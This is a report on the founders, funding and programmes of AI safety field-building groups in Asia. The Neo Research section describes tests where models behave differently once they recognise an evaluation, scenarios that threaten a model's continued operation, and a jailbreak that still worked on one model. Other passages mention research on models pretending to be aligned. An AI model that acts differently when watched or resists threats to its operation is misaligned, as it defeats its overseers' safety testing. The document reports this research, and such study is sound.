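# Founders of AI safety field-building organizations in Asia

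## What AI safety field-building is and which groups do it in Asia

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research or policy. Alignment is the part of this work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Field-building increases the number and skill of the people working in AI safety through courses, fellowships, events, shared offices and research networks.

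Since the early 2020s, a small number of founders have started field-building groups in Asia. Some groups meet once a month to discuss a paper. Others, such as Concordia AI in Beijing and the region-wide AI Safety Asia, are professional organizations that run research, training or policy programmes. The topic page *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, gives a fair list of the tasks these groups share. Field-builders introduce people to the risks of AI, point them to resources, teach them the existing literature and support those who already contribute. They also look after the field's funding, which is less visible work but matters a good deal to small groups.

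### From reading group to job

A reading group is the easiest first step for a computer science student in Tokyo or Taipei who has read something alarming about AI and wants to know whether it is true. *Communities*, a directory of groups on the website AISafety.com, lists one in each city. AI Safety Tokyo holds a monthly *benkyōkai* (study group), and students and alumni of National Taiwan University meet every two weeks. Such groups need only a room and someone willing to choose the papers, so volunteers and student societies can run them.

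The next step is an introductory course, which takes more organizing. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began in 2022, runs the standard ones online. AI Safety Collab runs another through local groups. Its winter round, from 26 January to 1 March 2026, consisted of an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten. The local organizer advertises the course, finds discussion leaders and holds meetups if there is demand. The central team handles applications, scheduling and the online infrastructure, which AI Safety Collab told prospective organizers reduces the work for small teams. Two volunteers in a city with no AI safety researchers can therefore offer a course without building it themselves.

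AI Safety Collab reported a completion rate of 54% in recent rounds, so an organizer who recruits ten people should expect about five to finish. The figure appeared in an advertisement for new organizers, alongside an average satisfaction score of 9.5 out of 10. The completion rate is easier to believe than the satisfaction score, because a higher rate would presumably have made the advertisement more appealing.

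The next step after an introductory course is a fellowship, a term used loosely for a fixed-term programme in which participants study or do research under a mentor. The Hanoi AI Safety Network's "intro fellowships" are similar to introductory courses, whereas MATS, one of the best-known research fellowships, brings participants to Berkeley for twelve weeks of mentored research and keeps some on for another six to twelve months. Technical training falls between the two. The Taipei group, for example, runs intensive workshops using the curriculum of ARENA, a programme that teaches the engineering skills needed for alignment research. Research fellowships need experienced mentors, a selection process and usually stipends, so specialist nonprofits tend to run them. Students in Asia often go abroad at this stage.

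The last step is a job at an AI company with a safety team, a research nonprofit, a university, a think tank or a government. Field-builders can help people get these jobs. A coworking space puts job-seekers near people who are hiring, and some funders pay people to switch careers. BlueDot's career transition grants, for instance, go up to $200,000.

### Independent groups and state institutes

AI safety field-building groups are easy to confuse with AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test AI models and study their risks. Singapore has one of each, with similar names. The Singapore AI Safety Hub is the field-building group, an independent organization that offers desks, talks, hackathons and networking events to people working on AI safety.

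The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a state body. According to its *About Us* page, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a statutory board, develops baseline policy and represents the institute in dealings with other governments. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which has had a S$50 million public grant since October 2022, does the technical work. The institute tests how well AI models and their safeguards work in languages other than English. It also tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. With Korea's state institute, it examined whether agents leak data during routine work.

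The roles overlap somewhat. The Digital Trust Centre aims to train 100 researchers and developers in digital trust, and the institute holds workshops and red-teaming challenges (contests in which people try to make a model misbehave) with partners in the region. These activities are field-building. But the institute answers to a government and can represent it, while an independent group answers to its founders, board and funders. This report covers the founders of independent groups.

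### A rough census

There is no official register of AI safety field-building groups. The closest equivalent is the AISafety.com directory, whose 30 March 2026 version has a little over 200 entries worldwide, including online forums and chat servers. Eighteen of the entries, about one in twelve, are groups in Asia.

| Place | Entries | Groups and activity level |
|---|---|---|
| India | 4 | Safety & Alignment Research India (very active); AI Safety India, AI Safety Initiative at BITS Pilani, AI Safety NIT Agartala (active) |
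| Vietnam | 3 | AnToàn.AI, Hanoi AI Safety Network (active); USTH Alignment and Rationality (semi-active) |
| Japan | 2 | AI Safety Tokyo (very active); AI Alignment Network (active) |
| Singapore | 2 | Singapore AI Safety Hub (very active); Align AI (semi-active) |
| Mainland China | 1 | Open Community for AI Safety China (active) |
| Hong Kong | 1 | HKU AI4Good (active) |
| Taiwan | 1 | NTU AI Safety Reading Group (active) |
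| Philippines | 1 | AI Safety Diliman (active) |
| Sri Lanka | 1 | AI SGE Sri Lanka Chapter (active) |
| Turkey | 1 | AI Safety Türkiye (active) |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | AI Safety UAE (active) |

India and Vietnam have the most entries, with seven of the eighteen between them. Korea and Israel have none. Three groups have the top rating of "very active", thirteen are rated "active" and two "semi-active". The Sri Lankan and Turkish groups work only partly on AI safety.

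The number of entries is a poor measure of size. At least six of the eighteen are single-university student groups, and four of those have no website. Student groups are fragile because their organizers graduate or get busy. The same directory lists AI Safety Uppsala, a Swedish group, as inactive because its original organizer no longer had time for it. It lists none of the Asian groups as inactive. They may all be healthy, but some may be too new to have lost their founders, or nobody may have reported the ones that stopped.

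AISafety.com, which compiles the directory, has only one full-time and one part-time employee, along with more than 30 volunteers and about $100,000 a year, according to its *About us* page. The site invites readers to suggest missing listings. In *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, its project manager, Bryce Robertson, acknowledged that lists of local groups generally go out of date and described a schedule of full sweeps through the database to prevent this. The directory can still go out of date within days. On 8 April 2026, nine days after the date on the directory, AI Safety Hong Kong's *Webinar* (2026) announced a new group in a city that had only one entry.

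The more serious omissions come from the directory's purpose, which is to help people find a community to join. It leaves out Concordia AI, AI Safety Asia, the Israeli nonprofit ALTER, and WhiteBox Research, a Filipino nonprofit that trains safety researchers. These organizations have staff and programmes, and a newcomer cannot join them the way they would join a reading group. The census therefore misses some of the most established field-builders in Asia. The zeros for Korea and Israel also call for caution, because Israel has ALTER and Korea has a state institute. The list depends on suggestions from English-speaking readers, so it could easily miss a group that works only in Korean or Hebrew.

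### Who pays

Few of these groups have anything to sell to the people they serve, so most depend on donations. The largest donations come from philanthropic funds. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of 1 November 2026 lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest of these funds. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Its open call for "capacity-building" covers training programmes, events, local groups and coworking spaces.

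For Asia, the more relevant funder is the Astralis Foundation, a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation. One of its main concerns is AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. In an August 2026 job advertisement, Astralis said it had mobilized more than $60 million that year and aimed to reach about $100 million by December. It is unclear how much of this goes to Asia. Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, so founders unknown to the foundation must first get its attention by email or through other people.

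The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pays for the AISafety.com directory, is easier to approach. Its money comes from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz. In its main 2026 round, it recommended 115 grants totaling $63 million.

Another source of funding is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider AI safety a priority. The movement's Long-Term Future Fund supported individuals and young organizations from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, and its interests include field-building. According to a July 2025 notice on the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* page, Open Philanthropy was passing its funding of university AI safety groups to Kairos,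 a nonprofit that supports student organizers.

BlueDot gives small grants of up to $20,000 for projects, events and travel. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants of all kinds, worth $9.15 million in total, or around $7,200 each. For a reading group that wants to grow, this is probably the most realistic first grant.

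Founders can also raise money publicly on Manifund, a website where anyone may post a proposal and donors choose which to support. AI Safety Asia asked for $100,000, with a minimum of $60,000, for an event around the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, and raised the full amount. Shi Hao Lee's proposal, *SEA Observatory*, was for an online hub for AI policy in Southeast Asia, which Lee said the region lacked. It raised nothing. Two cases prove little, but they fit the expectation that organizations with a track record do better at crowdfunding, where donors have to judge strangers quickly.

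Funding occasionally comes from outside the AI safety world. In 2025, the philanthropic foundation Luminate committed $110,000 over twelve months for AI Safety Asia, according to Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* page. Luminate classed the grant under "information ecosystems", and the formal recipient was the DotAsia Foundation.

### Dates and posts

A group can have two start dates, because it can run events, and even benefit from grants through another body, before it exists in law. The launch date is when it began public activity, and the incorporation date is when it became a legal entity, often months or years later. AI Safety Asia describes itself as "established in 2024", which could mean either. The accounts below keep the two dates separate. Where a source does not make clear which one it means, they call it a founding date and note the uncertainty.

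When sources conflict, this report relies on a group's own page over a third party's, because directories and funders often copy old information. The exception is when the group's page is clearly out of date, which is most common with staff names. The report therefore takes the name of a group's current head from the latest dated source and gives that source's date. If no source confirms a claim, the report notes this.

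## China and Singapore: Concordia AI and the Singapore AI Safety Hub

Concordia AI and the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) both have paid staff and try to connect Chinese and Western work on AI safety. Concordia started in Beijing and later opened a second office, in Singapore. SASH started as a shared office in Singapore and has since moved into research, including tests of Chinese AI models.

### Brian Tse and the founding of Concordia AI

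Brian Tse graduated from the University of Hong Kong, according to the introduction to Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a participant profile from a Singapore conference on AI, records that he worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI governance. Tse did not mention the bank in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from October 2025, where he said he started in AI about ten years earlier at Tsinghua University in Beijing. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, got him interested in how societies should govern AI.

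That interest led him to Britain, where he became affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization that began at Oxford. He advised the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body, and around 2019 he consulted for OpenAI on the release of early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution.

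Tse said he founded Concordia AI, earlier called Concordia Consulting, "around that time", without giving a year. The order of events suggests 2019 or soon after, but neither the founding year nor the date of incorporation is confirmed. GovAI's profile *Brian Tse*, online on 24 November 2026, lists him as founder and chief executive. It also lists several Chinese advisory roles, including one with the World AI Conference, the large annual gathering in Shanghai, and a seat on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance.

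### What Concordia does

Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, an organization run somewhat like a business but for a social purpose. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia sits on committees that write China's national AI standards, advises government bodies, and helps AI companies develop safety practices. It worked with the Shanghai AI Lab, another state-backed laboratory, to write a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. It also runs international forums for scientists, companies and officials.

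Abroad, Concordia is best known for providing information. Few Western researchers read Chinese policy documents, so Concordia summarizes them in English in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of the recent issues. Issue 31, of 29 October 2026, explained China's proposed export controls on AI. Four issues came out in September and October 2026, but the newsletter used to appear less often. One issue covered all of January to March 2025 because, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the staff had been busy with the AI summit in Paris and other research.

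Concordia also publishes a longer report, *State of AI Safety in China*. The first edition came out in October 2023, and the latest on 14 July 2026. For the 2025 edition, Concordia counted about 31 groups in China that had published several papers on AI safety. Most worked in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Identifying these groups helps build the field because foreign researchers can see whom to contact and Chinese students can see where to apply.

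More recently, Concordia has begun testing models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks how leading models perform on safety tests, and Concordia launched a second version at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. The platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, had not. An August update reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

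Tse has used the international AI summits to bring this work to governments. He attended the first, in Britain in November 2023, and Concordia AI wrote in its next China report that he had shared the first edition with other participants. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organizations invited to the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it published his remarks, which set out a three-step plan. Countries would first agree on red lines, risks that the international community might find intolerable. A network of testers in every country that builds advanced AI would then watch for signs that a model was approaching one. If a model crossed a threshold, agreed responses would follow, such as more safety research and human oversight until the developer could show that the system was safe.

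The plan depends on tests that countries trust, and Tse pointed out that several Chinese laboratories were already testing for cybersecurity risks, autonomy and dangerous scientific uses. He did not say who would decide whether a threshold had been crossed, which is probably the hardest part to agree on.

His colleague Kwan Yee Ng has worked on the main scientific report linked to the summits. Ng helped write the interim version presented in Seoul, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Ng among its contributors.

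Concordia's Singapore office gives it a base in a country that talks to both China and the United States. The office's opening date is unconfirmed. In July 2025 Concordia published a report on AI safety in Singapore and presented the findings at an event described in Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*. The report argues that a small state can help shape AI safety norms without building the most advanced models. Jonathan Lee, who co-wrote it, had worked on foreign affairs and defence for the Singapore government. SASH supported the event, and an official from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sat on the panel. In January 2026 IMDA supported another Concordia event, *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*, on the evidence for risks from advanced AI.

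### Does China take AI safety seriously?

In a 2025 essay for *Time*, Tse argued for Concordia's view that China cares about AI safety. Concordia AI's *Op-Ed* reprinted the essay's opening. Tse was answering a common argument in Washington and Silicon Valley that China does not care about AI safety, so any American caution would only hand China the lead. He cited a Politburo study session, led by President Xi Jinping, that warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI. China's national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments before the release of generative AI and had recently removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. The number of Chinese technical papers on the safety of advanced AI had more than doubled in a year.

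A critic can accept all of this and still doubt the conclusion, because "AI safety" covers different things in the two countries. Much of what Chinese regulators enforce concerns content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarized a state think tank report that found Chinese safety tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasize malicious intentions and the risks of the most advanced models. The removal of 3,500 products is therefore weak evidence of whether a Chinese company would hold back a model that could help someone build a weapon.

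Official statements about AI do not always create obligations. A new clause on AI in China's revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The Global AI Governance Action Plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference contained detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* judged the plan's implementation unclear.

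American security analysts object for a different reason. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to the United States. It says at least seven Chinese developers now produce formidable systems and release them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. This would worry the United States even if Chinese officials were sincere about safety, but it is hardly a reason for American companies to be less careful with their own models.

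Events since the essay have mostly supported Tse's argument. A new Chinese standards group held its first meeting on 31 March 2026, and its chair called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The national standards committee then made the safety of AI agents one of its priorities for the year. By September, the newsletter had reported that China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Tse had also complained that American and Chinese officials had not met to discuss AI risks since May 2024, but the two governments launched an AI dialogue in May 2026.

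Tse's essay convincingly rebuts the claim that China does not care about AI safety. The evidence that Chinese companies accept real limits on their most dangerous models is weaker, and Concordia's finding about loss of control suggests that official concern has not yet made those models much safer. Several of the facts that count against Tse's argument come from Concordia's own newsletter, which is a good reason to trust the newsletter, even though readers might expect Concordia to play down bad news because it advises Chinese government bodies.

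Open Community for AI Safety China is the only mainland group in the AISafety.com directory. Its founders and founding date do not appear to be public, and the latest evidence that it is active is the directory's March 2026 rating.

### SASH: from shared desks to research

SASH launched in early 2025, according to its *Head of Operations* (2026), a job advertisement from September 2026. It began as a place to work and meet in central Singapore. SASH advertised short talks by existing members in the invitation to its launch party, and 112 people attended. The five speakers came from Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research, The Future Society and PlethorAI. So Singapore already had people working on AI safety, mostly for organizations headquartered elsewhere, and SASH gave them a shared workspace.

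The founder, Miro Plueckebaum, divided his time between SASH and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research programme, according to SCAI's *Miro PLUECKEBAUM* (2025), a conference profile from April. He had previously worked at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and as a product lead in Singapore and Beijing at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. No source names a co-founder of SASH.

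In 2025 SASH advertised for an executive director based in Singapore, offering S$120,000 to S$150,000 a year, with applications due by 12 September (*Executive Director*, 2025). The new director would start a residency for visiting experts, bring existing training programmes to Singapore, build relations with government and manage the office. SASH still planned to be a local hub with a small team.

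SASH says that since December 2025 it has been turning into an international research organization focused on technical cooperation between East and West. It had been active for most of a year before it was incorporated as Singapore AI Safety Hub Ltd, a public company limited by guarantee, which is a common form for nonprofits. Scam.SG (2026), a business-checking site that copies public register data, gives the registration date as 29 December 2025.

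SASH then grew quickly, from the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to 10, according to the September 2026 advertisement. The advertisement says SASH planned to reach 20 within a few months and was looking for a permanent Singapore office for up to 40 people. Whether it has reached 20 is unconfirmed.

SASH also says its programmes attract up to 6,000 applicants per cohort, a striking number for an organization of ten people. This is good evidence of demand for training, but weaker evidence of how many researchers SASH has produced, because the advertisement doesn't include how many applicants get a place or finish. According to the advertisement, former participants now work in government, at leading AI companies and at other AI safety organizations, and academics at leading Chinese universities have helped deliver the programmes.

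SASH says it has published research on cyber risk and the governance of AI agents with the governments of Korea and Singapore. It has also built a portable device that demonstrates inference verification, a way of checking what AI hardware is doing when it runs a model. Such checks could be important to an international agreement, because governments that distrust each other need a way to confirm that the other side is complying. SASH describes the device as a proof of concept and has shown it to policymakers and AI company employees in the United States, China, Europe and Singapore.

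### Neo Research and its tests of Chinese models

The advertisement's boldest claim is that SASH published the first comprehensive, independent safety evaluation of a leading Chinese model. The advertisement does not name the model or the evaluation. The best match is a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro by Neo Research, an evaluation group that SASH was preparing to set up as a separate company.

Clement Neo founded Neo Research and leads its research, according to *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, AI Safety Speaker events' page for a talk he gave to AI Safety Hong Kong. He had been one of the five speakers at SASH's launch party, representing Apart Research. Plueckebaum is a co-founder of Neo Research, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, which described the results in June 2026. If SASH introduced Neo to Plueckebaum, it did what supporters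 of a shared office hope for, but the two may well have known each other already.

Neo Research adapted a test by the American AI company Anthropic. Researchers put a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation, then look for harmful behaviour. Neo Research wanted to know how often models identified the situation as a test and changed their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It also tried a three-year-old jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

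| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness | Old jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% | Not reported |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% | Resisted |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 39% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% | Worked |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Alibaba | Not reported | Resisted |

High evaluation awareness makes safety tests less reliable. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, it may not behave as well in ordinary use. China requires companies to pass assessments before they release models to the public, and those assessments are informative only if the models behave the same way after release.

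A low score is not necessarily a good sign either. DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognized the fictional scenario, and the researchers attributed its low score to weaker reasoning rather than better conduct. The old jailbreak also worked on it, but not on Kimi K2.6 or Qwen3.6-Max. The scores are therefore a poor ranking of the models' safety and are more useful as a warning about how far to trust each model's other test results.

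The American model had the highest score, so the results do not show a problem specific to China. Neo, who tests the models, told the *South China Morning Post* that Western companies such as Anthropic have responded by investing heavily in alignment research on this kind of risk, while Chinese companies have concentrated on capability. Neo's account supports the sceptical reply to Tse.

Whether the evaluation was the first of its kind depends on how "comprehensive" and "independent" are defined. By October 2025 Concordia's staff had contributed to a technical report that tested more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, and a preview of its monitoring platform included tests of DeepSeek models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its published comparisons cover capability and cost as well as cybersecurity skills, and as a government body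 it is not independent in SASH's sense. SASH may have produced the first detailed safety study of a single Chinese model by an independent group. The related claim that Neo Research is Asia's first independent evaluator of advanced models is harder to accept, given the work Concordia was already doing.

### Who runs SASH now

Plueckebaum is SASH's managing director and lives mainly in London, according to the September 2026 advertisement. The Business Times calls him founder and managing director in the byline of a 21 September 2026 article on how Singapore could help to pace AI development (*Miro Plueckebaum*, The Business Times). He wrote the article with Zac Richardson, SASH's special projects manager (*Zac Richardson*, The Business Times). Vivian Leung, the director of programmes, works in Singapore and spent 12 years in the United Nations and other multilateral bodies.

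The outcome of the 2025 search for an executive director is unconfirmed. The 2026 advertisement lists no executive director among SASH's leaders, and Plueckebaum and Leung seem to divide the work. SASH may have failed to find a candidate, or it may have dropped the post when its plans changed. Its most senior person spends most of his time in Britain, although the organization calls itself "rooted in Singapore". This makes some sense for a group that wants to connect China with the West, but it leaves much of the local work to Leung.

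SASH had three other changes under way in September 2026. It was finishing incorporating a British entity, Seabridge AI, and registering it as a charity. It was also preparing to make Neo Research a separate company, and planned to rebrand as a more global organization, presumably dropping "Singapore" from its name. The advertised head of operations would finish all three, for a salary of roughly US$125,000 to US$175,000 or more. None of these changes has been confirmed as complete.

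### Foreign organizations arrive

SASH is leaving its local role just as foreign organizations are moving into Singapore. FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, opened its first office outside the United States there in the summer of 2026, as FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026) reported on 4 August. A FAR.AI staff member had already spoken at SASH's launch party. The nonprofit's press release, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, said that FAR.AI had already held joint events with IMDA and was now studying the risks of advanced AI with the agency.

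Anthropic followed in October. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, reported that the company had opened a Singapore office and signed an agreement with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The company and the ministry will hold technical exchanges on evaluating Anthropic's models for safety and security.

These offices could fill a serious gap for people who train in Singapore. A local group can teach someone to do safety research, but until recently that person often had to move to London or California to be paid for it. FAR.AI also says it wants to grow with the local ecosystem, and SASH counts it among its partners.

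The effect on the groups themselves is less certain. Singapore has few officials who work on AI safety, and Concordia, SASH, FAR.AI and Anthropic all want their time. The larger organizations can also hire the best local researchers, possibly including those SASH has trained. SASH is moving towards verification and Chinese models, which an American company would find harder to work on because Chinese institutions may be reluctant to cooperate with it. As a result, Singapore may need someone else to provide the desks, talks and introductory events that SASH started with.

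## Japan, Korea, Israel and Turkey: research networks and study groups

Japan has the talks and study groups that Singapore may soon lose, but hardly any of its groups can pay anyone. Two of the best known are the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), which brings together academics and meets mainly in Japanese, and AI Safety Tokyo, which runs a study group in English. Korea has a state institute but no confirmed independent group. Israel has ALTER, a nonprofit that has largely moved from building a local field to writing international standards. Turkey has a volunteer community.

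### Koichi Takahashi, Ryota Kanai and ALIGN

ALIGN grew out of a two-day conference on alignment that Conjecture and Araya held for researchers in Japan in March 2023. Conjecture is the London company where SASH's founder once worked, and Araya is a Japanese neuroscience and AI company. They wanted a small event of 30 to 40 people that would produce ideas for research, according to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai, co-organized it. He had taught cognitive neuroscience at the University of Sussex, according to SCAI's *Ryota KANAI* (2023), and managed a Japanese government project on brain-machine interfaces.

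Kanai then co-founded ALIGN. The other founder appears to be its chair, Koichi Takahashi, who works at Keio University and at RIKEN, Japan's national research institute. Takahashi studies the use of AI in science, including a robot that found the best way to turn stem cells into retinal cells. Takahashi had also served as an expert on the government's draft guidelines for AI research in 2017.

Takahashi has given two dates for ALIGN's start. The programme of a June 2024 forum in Yokohama, OIST's *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), gives 2023. Takahashi's slides for his talk there, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024), give September 2024, which was still in the future. This could be a slip, since the slides also date the Future of Life Institute to 2024, when it began in 2014. Or Takahashi may have meant a planned legal founding, since Kadoi, a LessWrong user, described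 a symposium celebrating ALIGN's establishment that was probably the event ALIGN had scheduled for 9 September 2024. Either way, 2023 is the better launch date, because AI Safety Tokyo's founder was already writing about ALIGN before April 2024.

ALIGN had become a general incorporated association, a legal form many Japanese nonprofits take, by 6 December 2024, but the exact date is unconfirmed. *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2024), a list of members of a government council on AI from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names Takahashi as ALIGN's representative director on that date.

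In the Yokohama talk, Takahashi argued that ALIGN was needed because Japan had discussed AI governance for a decade but had concentrated on immediate problems such as bias, copyright and fake news. Few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. Takahashi called this a missed opportunity for a country that had many scientists and was the only Asian member of the G7. ALIGN planned to do research, build a community and explain the subject to the public. It hoped to make AI safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within a year and a half.

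The organization had already started webinars and study groups, and had run a contest with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence for scenarios about superintelligence. Ryuichi Maruyama, its provisional chief operating officer, invited Ryan Kidd of MATS to speak, and Kidd published the talk as *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*. Takahashi also announced an introductory alignment course for July 2024, the "first ever in Japanese". Whether it was the first depends on whether a study group counts as a course, because Masayuki Nagai of Effective Altruism Japan was already hosting one online, in Japanese, on introductory alignment material.

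Hayashi's *AIアライメントの新たな地平* (2025) contains the latest full list of ALIGN's leaders, from June 2025. Takahashi was the head and Kanai the co-founder. The directors were Ippei Fujisawa, a researcher at Araya, Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, and Yusuke Hayashi. Maruyama was still provisional chief operating officer. A 2026 account mentions six unnamed board members, which would match this list if Maruyama is counted. ALIGN had about 100 active members on Slack in June 2024 and more than 290 community members a year later. The second figure may include people who never post, so the actual growth was probably smaller.

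### Living alongside AI

Alignment usually concerns one AI system and the people who build or use it. Takahashi wanted ALIGN to cover broader questions, including how a society of people and increasingly autonomous AI systems could stay harmonious. Other members have taken this much further, and their interest in humans and AI living in symbiosis most distinguishes ALIGN from Western alignment groups. Kadoi linked this interest to Japan's animist and polytheist traditions, and to science fiction in which people befriend robots.

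Hayashi has a more technical reason for it. Hayashi studied quantum entanglement around black holes and then worked at the Bank of Japan before joining ALIGN, according to CCBT's *Hayashi Yusuke* (2025), a profile from a Tokyo arts and technology centre. The argument begins with AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable world it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate the weights, but theorists use it as a definition of the greatest possible intelligence.

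Hayashi argues that an agent cannot approach AIXI without increasing its own empowerment, roughly its power to affect what happens next. Developers who want very general intelligence must therefore give their agents more autonomy, and more autonomous agents tend to stop following instructions. Hayashi presented a paper on this, written with Takahashi, to AI Safety Tokyo's *勉強会しませんか* study group.

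Hayashi proposes a solution based on collective predictive coding, a theory by Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University. It explains how members of a group who learn from separate experiences come to share beliefs by exchanging words and other signs. Hayashi hopes that people and AI agents could make decisions together in this way, as equals.

The argument has two gaps. First, the result about empowerment concerns an ideal agent, so it is weak evidence of how disobedient real systems will become. Second, agents can share beliefs without sharing goals, just as two chess players can agree completely about the position while each tries to beat the other.

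Yamakawa has turned the idea into an organization. Yamakawa also chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese group interested in brain-like AI. Yamakawa, Hayashi and Yoshinori Okamoto had earlier proposed a research field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, about how humanity might live with AI it no longer controls. Yamakawa's *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025) added the hypothesis that advanced AI may come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions. On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa published a manifesto arguing that humanity's best hope is for diverse intelligences to flourish together and protect each other. Nearly 200 people had signed it by Yamakawa's *2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* the following month.

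The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter began within ALIGN on 1 January 2026. Yamakawa chairs it (Yamakawa, *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, 2026), with a council of 13 others that includes AI researchers, philosophers, entrepreneurs and a legal scholar. The chapter aims to study "AI immune systems", in which many AI systems watch and restrain one another, and the ethics that might emerge among machines. It had not yet written its mission when it launched.

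A reader of Yamakawa's *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* objected that people would have to solve the alignment problem before they could coexist as equals with a superintelligence, since an unaligned one would eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto implies more spending on alignment and doesn't promise equal coexistence. The reply is fair, but it makes symbiosis a goal that alignment research would serve, so the hard technical problem remains. Symbiosis would be a real alternative to solving that problem only if Yamakawa's unproven hypothesis about benevolent values were true.

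### Blaine William Rogers and AI Safety Tokyo

Blaine William Rogers founded AI Safety Tokyo, whose *Interested in AI Safety?* page calls Rogers "founder and organiser". In a funding proposal the group posted on Manifund, Rogers described starting it when no one else in Japan seemed inclined to work on AI safety. Rogers had a master's degree in computer science and mathematics and four years' experience as a machine learning engineer, and spoke Japanese. Because of visa problems, Rogers paid the costs personally.

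AI Safety Tokyo was founded in January 2023, according to its *自己紹介*, and Rogers also put the founding in early 2023. The group's EA Forum profile dates its events from 2022, but the earlier events may have been informal gatherings. Whether the group has ever incorporated is unconfirmed.

The study group held 47 weekly sessions in its first year, with an average of seven people at each. 52 people came, 31 of them more than once. The group now meets monthly, according to its study group page, the March 2026 AISafety.com directory and a later update from Rogers, though its outdated introductory page still describes a weekly seminar. Topics have included Japan's AI Promotion Act and research on language models that pretend to be aligned. Participants don't need a technical background, and many are mid-career professionals.

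By early 2025 about 100 people had attended, and average attendance was still seven, which is a good size for discussing a paper. Rogers had counted at least four members who changed their career plans or became much more involved in the first year. People in mid-career bring more skill than students but also have more to lose, and Rogers wrote that many of the regulars wanted to work on safety but could not find suitable jobs in Japan.

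The group reached far more people through the Technical AI Safety conference (TAIS), which it organized in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025 with Noeon Research, an AI company where Rogers also worked. The event page for TAIS 2025 shows 169 attendees.

Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024. Esa Koskinen now heads the group and introduced themselves as its volunteer director in a 2026 post, *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*.

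### Japan's missing money

Koskinen spent about 120 hours examining the finances of Japanese AI safety groups. ALIGN, AI Safety Tokyo and Shiba AI Lab each had six board members and almost no budget. Shiba AI Lab is a research group with about 35 researchers whose work has appeared at leading machine learning conferences. People close to Koskinen had sent 20 to 25 grant applications that year, and only small requests for venue fees succeeded.

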